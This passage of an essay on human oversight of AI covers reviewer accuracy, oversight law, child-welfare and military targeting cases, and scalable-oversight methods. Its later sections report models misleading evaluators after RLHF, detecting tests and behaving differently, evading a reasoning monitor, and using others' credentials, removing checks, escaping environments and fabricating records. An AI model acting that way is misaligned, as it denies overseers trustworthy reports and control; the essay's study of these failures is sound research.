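| Synergy where the AI alone did better than people | −0.54 |

AI advice therefore helped people, but on average a person and an AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Synergy was negative for choosing among fixed options (−0.27) and positive for creating content (+0.19), although the second figure rests on only 34 measurements and could be due to chance.

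Two cases from one of the experiments show the pattern. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people working with the AI 69%. In classifying images of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone again 73%, and people working with the AI 90%.

These percentages show the minimum number of times people overruled the AI. Out of every 100 hotel reviews, the AI got 73 right, and people with the AI got 69 right. They must therefore have overturned at least four of its correct answers, and more if they also corrected any of its mistakes. Out of every 100 birds, they got 17 more right than the AI did, so they must have corrected at least 17 of its 27 mistakes, or 63%.

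In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Malone suggests that people who are better at a task are probably also better at knowing when to trust the AI. This explanation fits both cases, but the meta-analysis didn't test it.

The experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, so they predate the current models. Vaccaro and colleagues also warn that researchers may have chosen tasks unlike those in real workplaces. However, *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports a similar pattern in a later trial, published in 2024. Fifty physicians worked through written cases, some with a language model and some without. Those with the model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided group.

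Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) offer a more hopeful reading in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis first posted in December 2025. They argue that the experiments gave people little chance to learn when to trust the AI. In a typical study, participants judged about 30 cases in one session, without practice and without being told whether their answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 papers in the meta-analysis included such feedback.

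Average synergy was +0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, although neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap was wider when the AI explained its advice, with averages of +0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. Perhaps people need to know how cases turned out before they can tell a good explanation from a merely plausible one. But none of the studies varied the feedback while keeping everything else the same, so other differences between them could explain the gap.

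If learning is the reason, many real reviewers are at a disadvantage because they get little feedback on their decisions. For example, an engineer who decides from a photograph that a building can stay open gets no feedback unless someone inspects the building or it collapses.

### The reviewer's arithmetic

Whether a reviewer improves a model's accuracy depends on three numbers. Let *e* be the share of cases the AI gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and *f* the share of the AI's correct answers that the reviewer wrongly overturns. The reviewer adds *ec* correct answers per case and removes (1 − *e*)*f*, so the net gain is

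*ec* − (1 − *e*)*f*

Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of errors and wrongly overturns 5% of correct answers. For 1,000 cases, the results are:

| | AI wrong in 20% of cases | AI wrong in 5% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| AI's errors | 200 | 50 |
| Errors the reviewer corrects | 120 | 30 |
| AI's correct answers | 800 | 950 |
| Correct answers the reviewer overturns | 40 | 47.5 |
| Net change in correct answers | +80 | −17.5 |
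| Correct answers in the end | 880 | 932.5 |

The same reviewer adds 80 correct answers when working with the weaker model and loses about 18 with the stronger one. The reviewer breaks even when *ec* = (1 − *e*)*f*, or *e* = *f*/(*c* + *f*), which here is 0.05/0.65, or about 7.7%. If the AI is wrong less often than that, the reviewer makes the final answers less accurate.

As models improve, reviewers must meet a very strict standard. If an AI is wrong in 1% of cases, a reviewer who catches 60% of the errors improves accuracy only if they overturn fewer than one in 165 correct answers. The share of errors caught, *c*, may also fall as the model improves, because the remaining errors are harder to spot and the reviewer has grown used to agreeing.

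Negative synergy means only that people with AI do worse than the better of the two alone, so the meta-analysis doesn't support Wilson and colleagues' inference that improved models may lead to poorer outcomes. In the table, the final result rises from 880 to 932.5 correct answers with the better model, even though the reviewer now does more harm than good. If the reviewer caught no errors, about 902 answers would still be correct with the better model.

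### Why accuracy doesn't settle whether to keep the reviewer

The formula counts every mistake equally, but some mistakes can do much more harm than others. Suppose 200 of 1,000 buildings are unsafe, and the model clears 10 of them and closes 40 sound ones, so it is wrong in 5% of cases. The agency lets the engineer close buildings that the model cleared, but not reopen closed ones without a visit. The engineer closes 6 of the 10 unsafe buildings that the model cleared, but also 38 of the 760 sound ones. The number of correct verdicts falls by 32. But if leaving an unsafe building open is 20 times as bad as closing a sound one, the engineer has prevented harm equal to 120 wrongful closures and caused 38.

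The model's error rate can also change suddenly. If a software fault raised it from 5% to 40%, the same reviewer would add 210 correct answers per 1,000 cases. Such faults would have to affect about one case in 13 before these gains made up for the losses on ordinary cases. Auditing a sample of cases might detect a lasting fault with less work, but a reviewer could stop a wrong decision before it took effect.

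Reviewers may also consider things that the accuracy score leaves out, such as whether a family has anywhere else to go. Nor does accuracy measure control, since a reviewer who approves everything decides nothing but leaves the model's accuracy unchanged. An organisation that keeps a reviewer for the sake of control should therefore find out how much accuracy it loses and explain why the control is worth the loss. It could reduce the loss by using deferral, so that the reviewer sees mainly the cases the model is likely to get wrong.

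### Oversight rules and "humanwashing"

Governments often allow an algorithm to be used only if a person oversees it. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents that call for such oversight. Some restrict decisions made solely by software, some require that a person be free to override the algorithm, and some require "meaningful" oversight. They all rest on the assumption that people can reliably tell when an algorithm is wrong, which Green argues the evidence doesn't support.

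Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in several parts of the United States often overrode recommendations based on risk scores, but frequently to detain people recommended for release. They were also often harsher towards Black defendants than white defendants with the same score.

Green's larger objection is that oversight rules make faulty algorithms look acceptable. In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court had doubts about the accuracy and fairness of COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, but allowed it in sentencing as long as judges used their own discretion. Green argues that the court should have examined whether the tool was good enough to use at all. Austria's public employment service praised its algorithm as objective and precise, then answered critics by calling it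 only a "second opinion". If something goes wrong under such an arrangement, the blame falls on a front-line worker who had no part in choosing or designing the tool.

Green proposes that an agency first justify in writing its use of an algorithm and give evidence that the planned oversight works. The agency could adopt the algorithm only after public review and approval. This would give the public some power over the rules, instead of leaving one official to correct the results.

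Wilson and colleagues call a related practice "humanwashing." Just as greenwashing makes a product sound environmentally friendly, humanwashing uses phrases such as "human in the loop" to make an AI system sound safe, without disclosing its drawbacks. They point out that the phrase once described an actual loop, in which a remotely operated machine's sensors sent information to a person, who sent instructions back to the machine. A system that scores loan applications usually has no such path for a person's instructions to return to it.

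One recommended way to test a claim that a person controls an AI system's decisions is to ask whether the person helps train the model or make decisions, what effect they are supposed to have, and what evidence there is of that effect. If they have no evident effect on decisions, the claim is probably humanwashing, meaning that it overstates human involvement. The questions are good, but a lack of published evidence shows only that a claim is unproven, since the person may still be doing useful work that nobody has measured.

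### Child-welfare workers who overrode wrong scores

The best evidence against general pessimism about reviewers comes from child protection. In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave its hotline workers a tool that scores each report of possible abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. The workers decide which reports to investigate. The tool labeled reports with the highest risk of a child's removal from home "mandatory", and workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them.

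A technical fault then caused the tool to display some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the correct scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Workers investigated 66% of all reports with the mandatory label, but only 57% of those given it by mistake.

The difference was larger when the tool had understated the risk. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have had a higher score, compared with about 30% of the others. They seem to have chosen well, since more than half of the investigated reports with understated scores led to services for the family, compared with 15% of the other investigated reports in that range.

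The workers clearly did more than copy the tool's scores. But they still investigated most of the reports it had wrongly labelled mandatory, and they showed little sign of correcting overstated risks below the highest range of scores. Most of the wrong scores were also close to the right ones.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons. The workers could hear the caller's account and look up the family's records, which were often correct even when the tool had misread them. They had also learned to judge cases before the tool existed. Workers hired later might not have that skill.

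Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, tested a similar tool in another US county with a randomised trial of 4,681 reports. Teams of about five social workers discussed each report. For a randomly selected group of reports, they could consult the algorithm's score but were free to ignore it. Children in the group with the tool had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, even though the teams investigated the same share of families with or without it.

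The teams considered more than the scores when choosing which families to investigate. Notes from their discussions suggest that the tool led them to pay attention to information it didn't use, such as recent changes in a family's circumstances. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the tool did better than the algorithm would have done alone. This estimate is less certain because letting the algorithm decide would have been illegal and impractical, so they had to use other data to infer how it would have done.

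Green had cited the Allegheny study as an exception. That study and the trial show that reviewers can have real influence when they have independent information, relevant experience and freedom to disagree. An organisation can't assume either way whether its own reviewers meet these conditions.

### What EU law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment, credit scoring and border control, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse a result, and stop the system safely. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, at least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border uses. The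 European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current text.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them after delays in preparing technical standards and national supervision. Under the amended *Article 113*, they apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of how people use them. For systems built into regulated products, they apply from 2 August 2028, according to the law firm VdA.

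When Article 14 applies, it will give overseers the right powers on paper, but it sets no minimum share of errors they must catch. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and working context as causes of automation bias. For example, knowing about the bias won't help overseers much if their employer allows them ten seconds per case.

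Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. An organisation relying on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

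Official guidance treats a decision as solely automated if people agree with the algorithm too often, so that organisations can't avoid Article 22 by adding a reviewer who approves everything. But Green points out that a reviewer can meet this standard by overriding correct advice.

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR. By spring 2026, a draft compromise among member states no longer included a plan to weaken Article 22, according to *The Digital Omnibus* by EDRi, a digital rights organisation. Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR* reported that member states were still discussing a revised text on 27 May 2026. The existing Article 22 applies until an amendment becomes law.

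### A test with planted errors

An organisation can test its reviewers by giving them cases with known answers and deliberately wrong advice. The earthquake agency could do so in five steps:

1. Send engineers to inspect 500 buildings in person. Mix photographs of these buildings into the normal queue, with wrong advice for 100 and correct advice for 400.
2. For half of the test cases in each group, have the reviewer record a verdict before the advice appears.
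3. Count correct and incorrect overrides separately.
4. Record how long the reviewer spends on each case and which evidence they open.
5. Check whether the reviewer can refuse the advice without needing approval or risking a penalty, and whether the refusal takes effect.

Reviewers should know that some cases are tests but not which ones. The test cases should be buildings that an engineer other than the reviewers has already inspected. The agency already knows the condition of these buildings, so it can discard the test verdicts before anyone acts on them. Reviewing 500 test cases at three minutes each takes 25 hours.

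Mixing the test cases into 2,000 ordinary ones is important because reviewers who notice that a fifth of the advice is wrong will become more careful than usual. In the combined queue, only 4% of the cases contain planted errors.

The second step separates automation bias from lack of skill. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, describes a standard measure of this bias, which is the number of cases where someone was right at first but changed to a wrong answer because of the advice.

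| First verdict | AI's advice | Final verdict | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Automation bias overturned a good judgment |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The reviewer caught the error |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The reviewer couldn't have caught the error unaided |
| Wrong | Right | Right | The advice helped |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The reviewer rejected good advice |

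Kahn and colleagues used this design in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets identified a military target, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. Comparing the two advisers helps distinguish deference to machines from deference to advice in general. The cadets were better than members of the public of similar age and education at judging when to trust the algorithm. Their training may explain this, but the scenario was imaginary and fewer than half of the invited cadets took part.

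Recording a first verdict also reduces over-reliance on the AI, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*. So the agency should show the advice first in the other half of the test cases, if its engineers normally work that way. If they do much better when they judge first, the agency has found an easy way to improve their decisions.

The test has to be large enough to show whether reviewers reduce errors. If reviewers catch 60 of the 100 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for *c* is about 50% to 69%. If they wrongly overturn 20 of the 400 correct answers, the interval for *f* is about 3.3% to 7.6%. Given these ranges, the break-even error rate could be anywhere from 5% to 13%. The agency could conclude that reviewers help a model that is wrong 20% of the time, but it couldn't tell whether they help one that is wrong 8% of the time.

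A good score on planted errors doesn't show that a reviewer would catch every kind of mistake. The agency can plant only the errors it has thought of, and an engineer who sees the same outdated photograph as the model can't tell that a wall has fallen since it was taken.

### The Maven system in the Iran war

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, missiles hit an elementary school in Minab. The strike killed 123 children, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The article summarises a Bloomberg report on an unpublished Pentagon investigation, which attributed the strike to the United States. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reported that, as of September, the US military had not officially acknowledged responsibility.

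The US military was using Palantir's targeting platform, the Maven Smart System. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) explains that Maven combines satellite images, drone video and other data, classifies targets and recommends weapons. Maven used Anthropic's Claude model to rank targets by importance. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

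Accounts of what went wrong differ. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), published in March, cited former military officials and others familiar with the campaign. They blamed the people who compile target lists, and said the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, not fixed sites like this one. Bloomberg later agreed that the intelligence was out of date, but reported that some personnel had also relied too heavily on Maven, expecting it to flag old or inconsistent information. Officials also blamed the shortened time for finalising targets and cuts to the staff who protect civilians. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

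These accounts are partly compatible, since an outdated record could have caused the error and reliance on Maven could have kept people from noticing it. But they differ on how much the AI contributed. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites Bloomberg's report that Maven recommended the school site as a target. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (2026) says the available reporting doesn't establish that an AI system independently decided to attack the school.

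Both sides of the dispute can accept that a human had the final say. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, said that people kept the final authority over what to attack and when. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision in Minab. Knowing that a human had the final say is not enough to answer the questions in the planted-error test.

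One question is whether anyone formed an independent judgment. An intelligence analyst did in 2019, noticing that the site had changed, but recorded this in a tool with no connection to the official target database, as The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* explains. Commanders never received the note. Albergotti's sources said that human reviewers would also have looked at the target 24 to 48 hours before the strike, but if they had only outdated information, they had little reason to doubt it.

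The time per target is also unclear. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but many people worked at once, and the military had chosen some targets long before the war, so we can't tell from the average how long anyone spent on the school. Kahn and colleagues report that before 2026, one Army unit using Maven needed only 20 people to match an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. That leaves far fewer people who might notice a mistake, unless the unit uses some of the time it saves for checking.

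Commanders had the authority to refuse a target, but that authority is of little use without a sign that something is wrong. Target vetting, an optional check of the intelligence behind a target, could have given them grounds to refuse, but The Decoder's article says it is unclear whether anyone carried it out.

The accounts give no figures for how many of Maven's recommendations people rejected, or how many of those rejections were right. Military Times cites Defense Department data showing that Maven correctly identifies objects about 60% of the time. The problem in Minab was an old record of what the building was for, so that figure can't explain the strike, but it does show why the military needs to know how many errors its reviewers catch.

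After the strike, Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and began using AI more widely to verify intelligence. It could test these changes in an exercise by putting sites on the target list that have changed use, such as a former barracks that is now a clinic. Counting how many of these sites reviewers remove, with and without the AI checks, would give better evidence of human control than a statement that a person approved each strike.

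## Keeping control when AI outperforms the people who check it

An engineer can improve on a model's assessment of a building if they can assess it better than the model does. Michelucci and Dickinson's 2016 proposal also relied on people being better than machines at their part of the task, since it gave them the work that machines couldn't do. Once a model outperforms its overseer, the overseer has to assess answers that they couldn't have produced themselves.

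Checking the work of an AI that outperforms its overseers isn't always hard, because some answers are easier to check than to find. Anyone who can multiply can confirm that 8,051 is 83 times 97, though finding those two numbers takes much longer. A forecast of how a cracked building will behave in the next aftershock is harder to check. An overseer who can't check it has to rely on the model's past record or on an explanation, which may contain a mistake the overseer doesn't notice.

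### Where people have lost their lead

Generative AI can now do many of the tasks researchers used to send to crowds, as Oppenlaender and colleagues found in their review of the HCOMP conference. In medicine, AI has also outperformed trained professionals on some tests. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing Than Real Doctors* reports on a study of Microsoft's system MAI-DxO, published in *Science* in October 2026. MAI-DxO started with a patient's initial complaint, then chose which questions to ask and which tests to order. It correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians who could consult reference material. On 325 emergency cases, the figures were 80.3% and 46.8%.

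All the cases were simulated, and the physicians worked alone. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out that hospitals usually give such difficult cases to specialists or teams, whom Microsoft didn't test, so the study doesn't show that the system beats the best available human care. But a clinic that wanted a doctor to check the system's diagnoses might well assign a single generalist. By the reviewer's arithmetic, a doctor who caught 30% of the system's errors on the hard cases would still make the results worse if they overturned more than about 6% of its correct diagnoses.

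MAI-DxO is organised like a human computation workflow, except that AI agents fill all the roles. They question the patient, order tests and discuss the diagnosis. This division of labour helped weaker models most. It raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score on the hard cases from 46.4% to nearly 69%, while GPT-5, which already scored 78.9% with a short prompt, gained only about four points.

Some researchers still see a lasting role for human perception. In a 2026 report on citizen science to which Michelucci contributed, Fortson and colleagues say that people can catch and explain anomalies, biases and contextual errors that AI alone misses. Gravity Spy's volunteers did this, but the classifier they worked with was limited to a fixed list of labels. Their success is weak evidence about general-purpose models, which can describe things they have no label for.

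People have kept more of their role in AI research itself. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026) is a Russian article summarising Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). It reports that AI writes more than 75% of the lab's production code, but about 88% of changes still need a person's corrections, and a person checks every change before release. People remain essential for choosing research directions, designing experiments and working out why a training run has gone wrong. The Argon model solves only about half the tasks in an internal test.

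The share of code changes that staff delegated completely to an agent rose from 7.5% in April 2026 to 11.9% in September. It would pass half in spring 2030 if it kept rising by the same number of percentage points each month, or in early 2028 if it kept growing at the same percentage rate. Two measurements are too few to show which is more likely. For now, the lab's engineers can check AI-written code because they learned to write code themselves.

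### Splitting a question into parts that people can check

Researchers call the problem of supervising systems that outperform their supervisors "scalable oversight". The main proposals are forms of human computation, because they give people a small step they can do and use software or AI to build a larger judgment from it.

Asking people only to approve or reject a model's answers can make their checks less reliable. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models on human approval and gave evaluators only a few minutes per answer. The models became more convincing but no better at the tasks. The rate at which evaluators accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points on questions about long texts and 18.3 points on programming problems.

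Ought, a non-profit research organisation, studied an alternative called factored cognition, in which many people solve a hard problem together while each sees only a small part of it. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), Ought gave participants single steps from short arguments about film reviews, without showing them the review or the other steps. Participants exposed some false arguments by spotting an implausible step, but they disagreed so often about which steps were valid that Ought called the method brittle, even for arguments with only a few steps.

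Small error rates add up quickly in a long argument. If an argument has 20 valid steps and a judge wrongly rejects 5% of valid steps, all 20 pass only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). If three independent judges decide each step by majority vote, the chance of wrongly rejecting a valid step falls to 0.7% and the whole argument passes 86% of the time, but checking it takes 60 judgments instead of 20. The extra votes help less if the judges share a misunderstanding.

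Amplification uses the same idea to train a model. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei proposed it in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018):

1. A person takes a question that is too hard to answer directly and breaks it into smaller ones.
2. Copies of a model answer these, and the person combines the answers.
3. Training teaches the model to produce the combined answer in one go.
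4. The person uses copies of the improved model to tackle harder questions, and the cycle repeats.

If each question splits into three, a model trained for ten rounds imitates the result of answering 59,049 small questions, more than anyone would have had time to ask. In the original experiments, models learned to solve five kinds of algorithmic problem, such as finding the shortest path through a network, without being given correct answers to the hard versions. But the experiments used a program that could already split these problems instead of a person.

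In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), Wu, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tried a related method with real people and whole books. A version of GPT-3 summarised short passages, then summarised the summaries, until only one was left. People could judge each step without reading the book. Readers who knew the whole book gave 6 out of 7 to 5% of the final summaries and 5 out of 7 to another 15%. Summaries written by people averaged about 6. Many of the rest of the model's summaries read like lists of events. A theme that runs through a novel may be barely visible in any one chapter, so each passage summary can be accurate and still leave it out.

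Ought had better results when a person could revise how the work was split. In *Iterated Decomposition* (2023), Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues looked through a model's intermediate steps, found the one that failed and divided it further. Accuracy at describing the placebo used in a medical trial rose from 25% to 65%, and accuracy on questions about language-technology papers rose from 38% to 69%. The person supervised the procedure and did not need to answer each question.

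Splitting a task into small steps can work even for very long tasks when the right steps are known. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) used models to solve the Towers of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to a model handled one move, and the software accepted an answer once it led the alternatives by a set number of votes. Voting can evidently stop errors from piling up, but a textbook rule fixes every move in this puzzle.

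Most hard questions have no such rule, and some may not split at all. Suppose a building has three cracks that are each harmless alone but together mean the foundation has shifted. Volunteers who each judged one crack would all answer correctly, but the agency would leave a dangerous building open. Someone could similarly hide a harmful feature in a program by spreading it over 20 edits, none of them suspicious by itself.

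### AI critics

Another approach leaves the answer whole and trains a second model to point out its flaws. A person who would miss a bug in a thousand lines of code can often confirm it once shown the line. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI found that people noticed about 50% more flaws in summaries when they could read a model's criticisms.

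OpenAI then trained a model to critique code, as described in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written and described each bug as if they had just found it, which gave the critic known errors to practise on. On mistakes that ChatGPT had made by itself, reviewers preferred the critic's comments to those of human contractors 63% of the time. The critic also reported problems that didn't exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone, so they still contributed mainly by filtering out some of these false reports.

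That filtering gets harder as the model under review improves. Suppose a critic objects to 80% of faulty code changes and, mistakenly, to 10% of sound ones. For 1,000 changes:

| | 5% of changes are faulty | 1% of changes are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Justified objections | 40 | 8 |
| Mistaken objections | 95 | 99 |
| Share of objections that are justified | 30% | 7% |

A reviewer who finds that 13 objections out of 14 are mistaken will be tempted to dismiss the next one.

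How the critic presents its findings also affects how much people rely on it. In the 2025 fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, raters relied too heavily on the AI when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. They trusted it more appropriately when it showed them only search results and evidence.

The most serious weakness is that people can check only the objections the critic raises. If the critic has the same blind spot as the model it reviews, it will miss the same mistakes. Saunders and colleagues also found signs that models were better at telling good answers from bad ones than at explaining what was wrong, so a critic may leave out flaws that it can detect.

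AI companies already use something like critics to watch agents at work. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes it as typical for one frontier AI agent to monitor another by reading its actions and written reasoning. But in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible weakened in their tests of new models, some faster than the institute had expected in May. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz cites a finding from Google's safety report that Argon can often get past a monitor that reads its reasoning when it has a motive to, although doing so hurts its performance on hard tasks.

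### Debate before a human judge

In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a person picks the winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in *AI safety via debate* (2018), on the theory that a lie is harder to defend than to refute. Each round narrows the dispute. If one side claims that a conclusion follows from ten points, the other attacks the weakest, and the first side then breaks that point into ten more. After six rounds, the judge has to check only one step of a million-step argument.

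Irving and colleagues showed mathematically that, with perfect debaters, a judge who can only check simple steps could settle a much larger class of problems by hearing a debate than by reading one side's proof. They also ran a small experiment without human participants, in which two programs took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a judge program. One program argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge, which saw only six pixels, was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% when the debaters chose them.

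The best-known test with human judges is *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). The debaters had read a long story and could quote from it, while the judges answered questions without seeing the text. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without one. Weaker AI models acting as judges were right 76% of the time after a debate and 48% without one.

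These judges were weaker mainly because the researchers had hidden the story from them. A verified quotation can give a judge missing information, but not better understanding. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested AI judges on a wider range of tasks in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked. On other tasks, it gave mixed results compared with letting the judge answer directly.

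Oversight remains difficult when a system is much more capable than its overseer. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measured how often weaker models could successfully oversee stronger ones in four games. It rated ability on the Elo scale from chess, where a player with a 400-point advantage is expected to score about 91%. At that gap, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in debate, but only 13.5% in a game of social deception and 10.0% in finding a backdoor hidden in code. The rates fell further with stronger systems.

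Debate has had better results on disputed public questions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues asked people to judge claims about COVID-19. Debates between two AI advisers made participants about 10% more accurate overall than a single adviser did. The gain was 15.2% for people with mainstream beliefs but only 4.7% for sceptics, who had more to learn.

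Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem* (2020) describes how judges can still be persuaded of falsehoods, even when the honest debater knows the argument is wrong. Suppose the dishonest side presents an argument with 100 steps, one of them false, and neither debater knows which. The honest side can say only that there must be a mistake somewhere. If the judge picks a step at random, it will be sound 99 times out of 100. The judge can't distrust all long arguments either, because many true conclusions need them.

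Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) proposed a repair in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One model breaks the claim into parts, and the other assigns each part a probability of being true, which lets the second model express doubt without locating the error. They proved that an honest debater can win this game without needing far more computing power than its opponent, provided that the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in the probabilities. The proof is a real theoretical advance, but it doesn't show whether human judges can supply reliable enough answers at the last step. Ought's participants disagreed about arguments with a handful of steps, which is a reason for doubt.

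### When a model can tell that it is being tested

All of these experiments used questions whose answers the researchers knew, and the gold-standard items used to measure a volunteer's reliability also have known answers. Such tests are informative only if the contributor behaves the same way on test items as on real ones.

Crowd workers have already exploited this weakness. Oppenlaender and colleagues note that workers learned to pass attention checks, and that later research showed how they could game gold questions. AI models can now do something similar without coordinating with anyone. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged in December 2026 that each generation of its models is better at detecting tests. Inconsistent tool outputs, synthetic data or an obstacle that looks planted can reveal a test, even in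 a simulation OpenAI built from real conversations.

Suppose the earthquake model treats 80% of gold-standard items and 10% of ordinary cases as tests, and that it makes a mistake in 1% of the cases it treats as tests and in 10% of the others. The agency would measure an error rate of 2.8% on the gold-standard items, but the real rate on ordinary cases would be 9.1%, more than three times as high.

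The agency couldn't correct for this by assuming that models always behave better under test. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen of OpenAI compared how well six models respected warnings in a test and in similar situations from real use of the company's coding tool. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models' written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 57.0–83.7% of test attempts, compared with 4.6–23.5% in real use.

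Success depended on the models' guess about the purpose of the test. They succeeded in 61.3% of attempts when they correctly inferred that they should respect the warning, but in only 22.8% when they inferred that they should resist a malicious instruction. The test cases only roughly matched real ones, and six models is a small sample. Even so, the study suggests that a known-answer test can partly measure how well a model guesses what the examiner wants.

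An audit sample avoids this problem if the agency draws it from real decisions the model has already made, because there is then no test to detect. But unlike test cases, these decisions have no answers known in advance, so a weaker human judge has to work out the right answers and may be unable to. Sometimes people can find the answer later, as when an engineer opens up a wall or a patient's further tests confirm or refute a diagnosis.

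OpenAI also uses AI agents with large amounts of computing power to search for bad behaviour. The agents have found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked their progress, tried to leave a closed environment to recover lost data, and fabricated records without telling the user. These findings show that such audits can detect bad behaviour, but not how much they miss. *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which UK AISI published before its latest results, drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how audits, monitoring and incident investigations might all become less reliable.

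### Speed, volume and loss of skill

Even a capable reviewer needs time to check each change. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that staff submitted 30% more code changes in the four weeks after Argon's launch, according to Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes' is the wrong question*. If the same reviewers spent the same total time on them, each change would get 23% less time. Pichai also said that the number of changes Google had to reverse fell by a third. This suggests that the code got better, but the number would also fall if reviewers noticed fewer faults, because a company reverses only the changes that someone has noticed are faulty.

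Reviewers may also lose the skill that qualified them. The clearest measured case comes from four Polish colonoscopy centres, where experienced doctors began using AI that highlights possible growths on screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without the AI before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after, a relative drop of about a fifth.

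The study was not a randomised trial, and another possible explanation is that the doctors were tired or hurried. The centres carried out 74% more colonoscopies in the later period than before (1,382, including 734 with AI). The result is still worrying for a system that depends on people to take over when the AI fails, because under either explanation people would perform worse after the AI was introduced.

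The loss may be harder to measure in newcomers because they never acquire the skill. An agency that gives all the easy buildings to its model will eventually have engineers who have never assessed such a building without the model.

### Competition

A lender that has a person review every application might reply in two days, while a rival that lets a model decide replies in a minute. Borrowers will tend to choose the rival. Both lenders might prefer that every lender keep human reviewers, but each loses business by being the only one to do so. As models improve, the lender with human reviewers may not even be able to claim that its decisions are more accurate.

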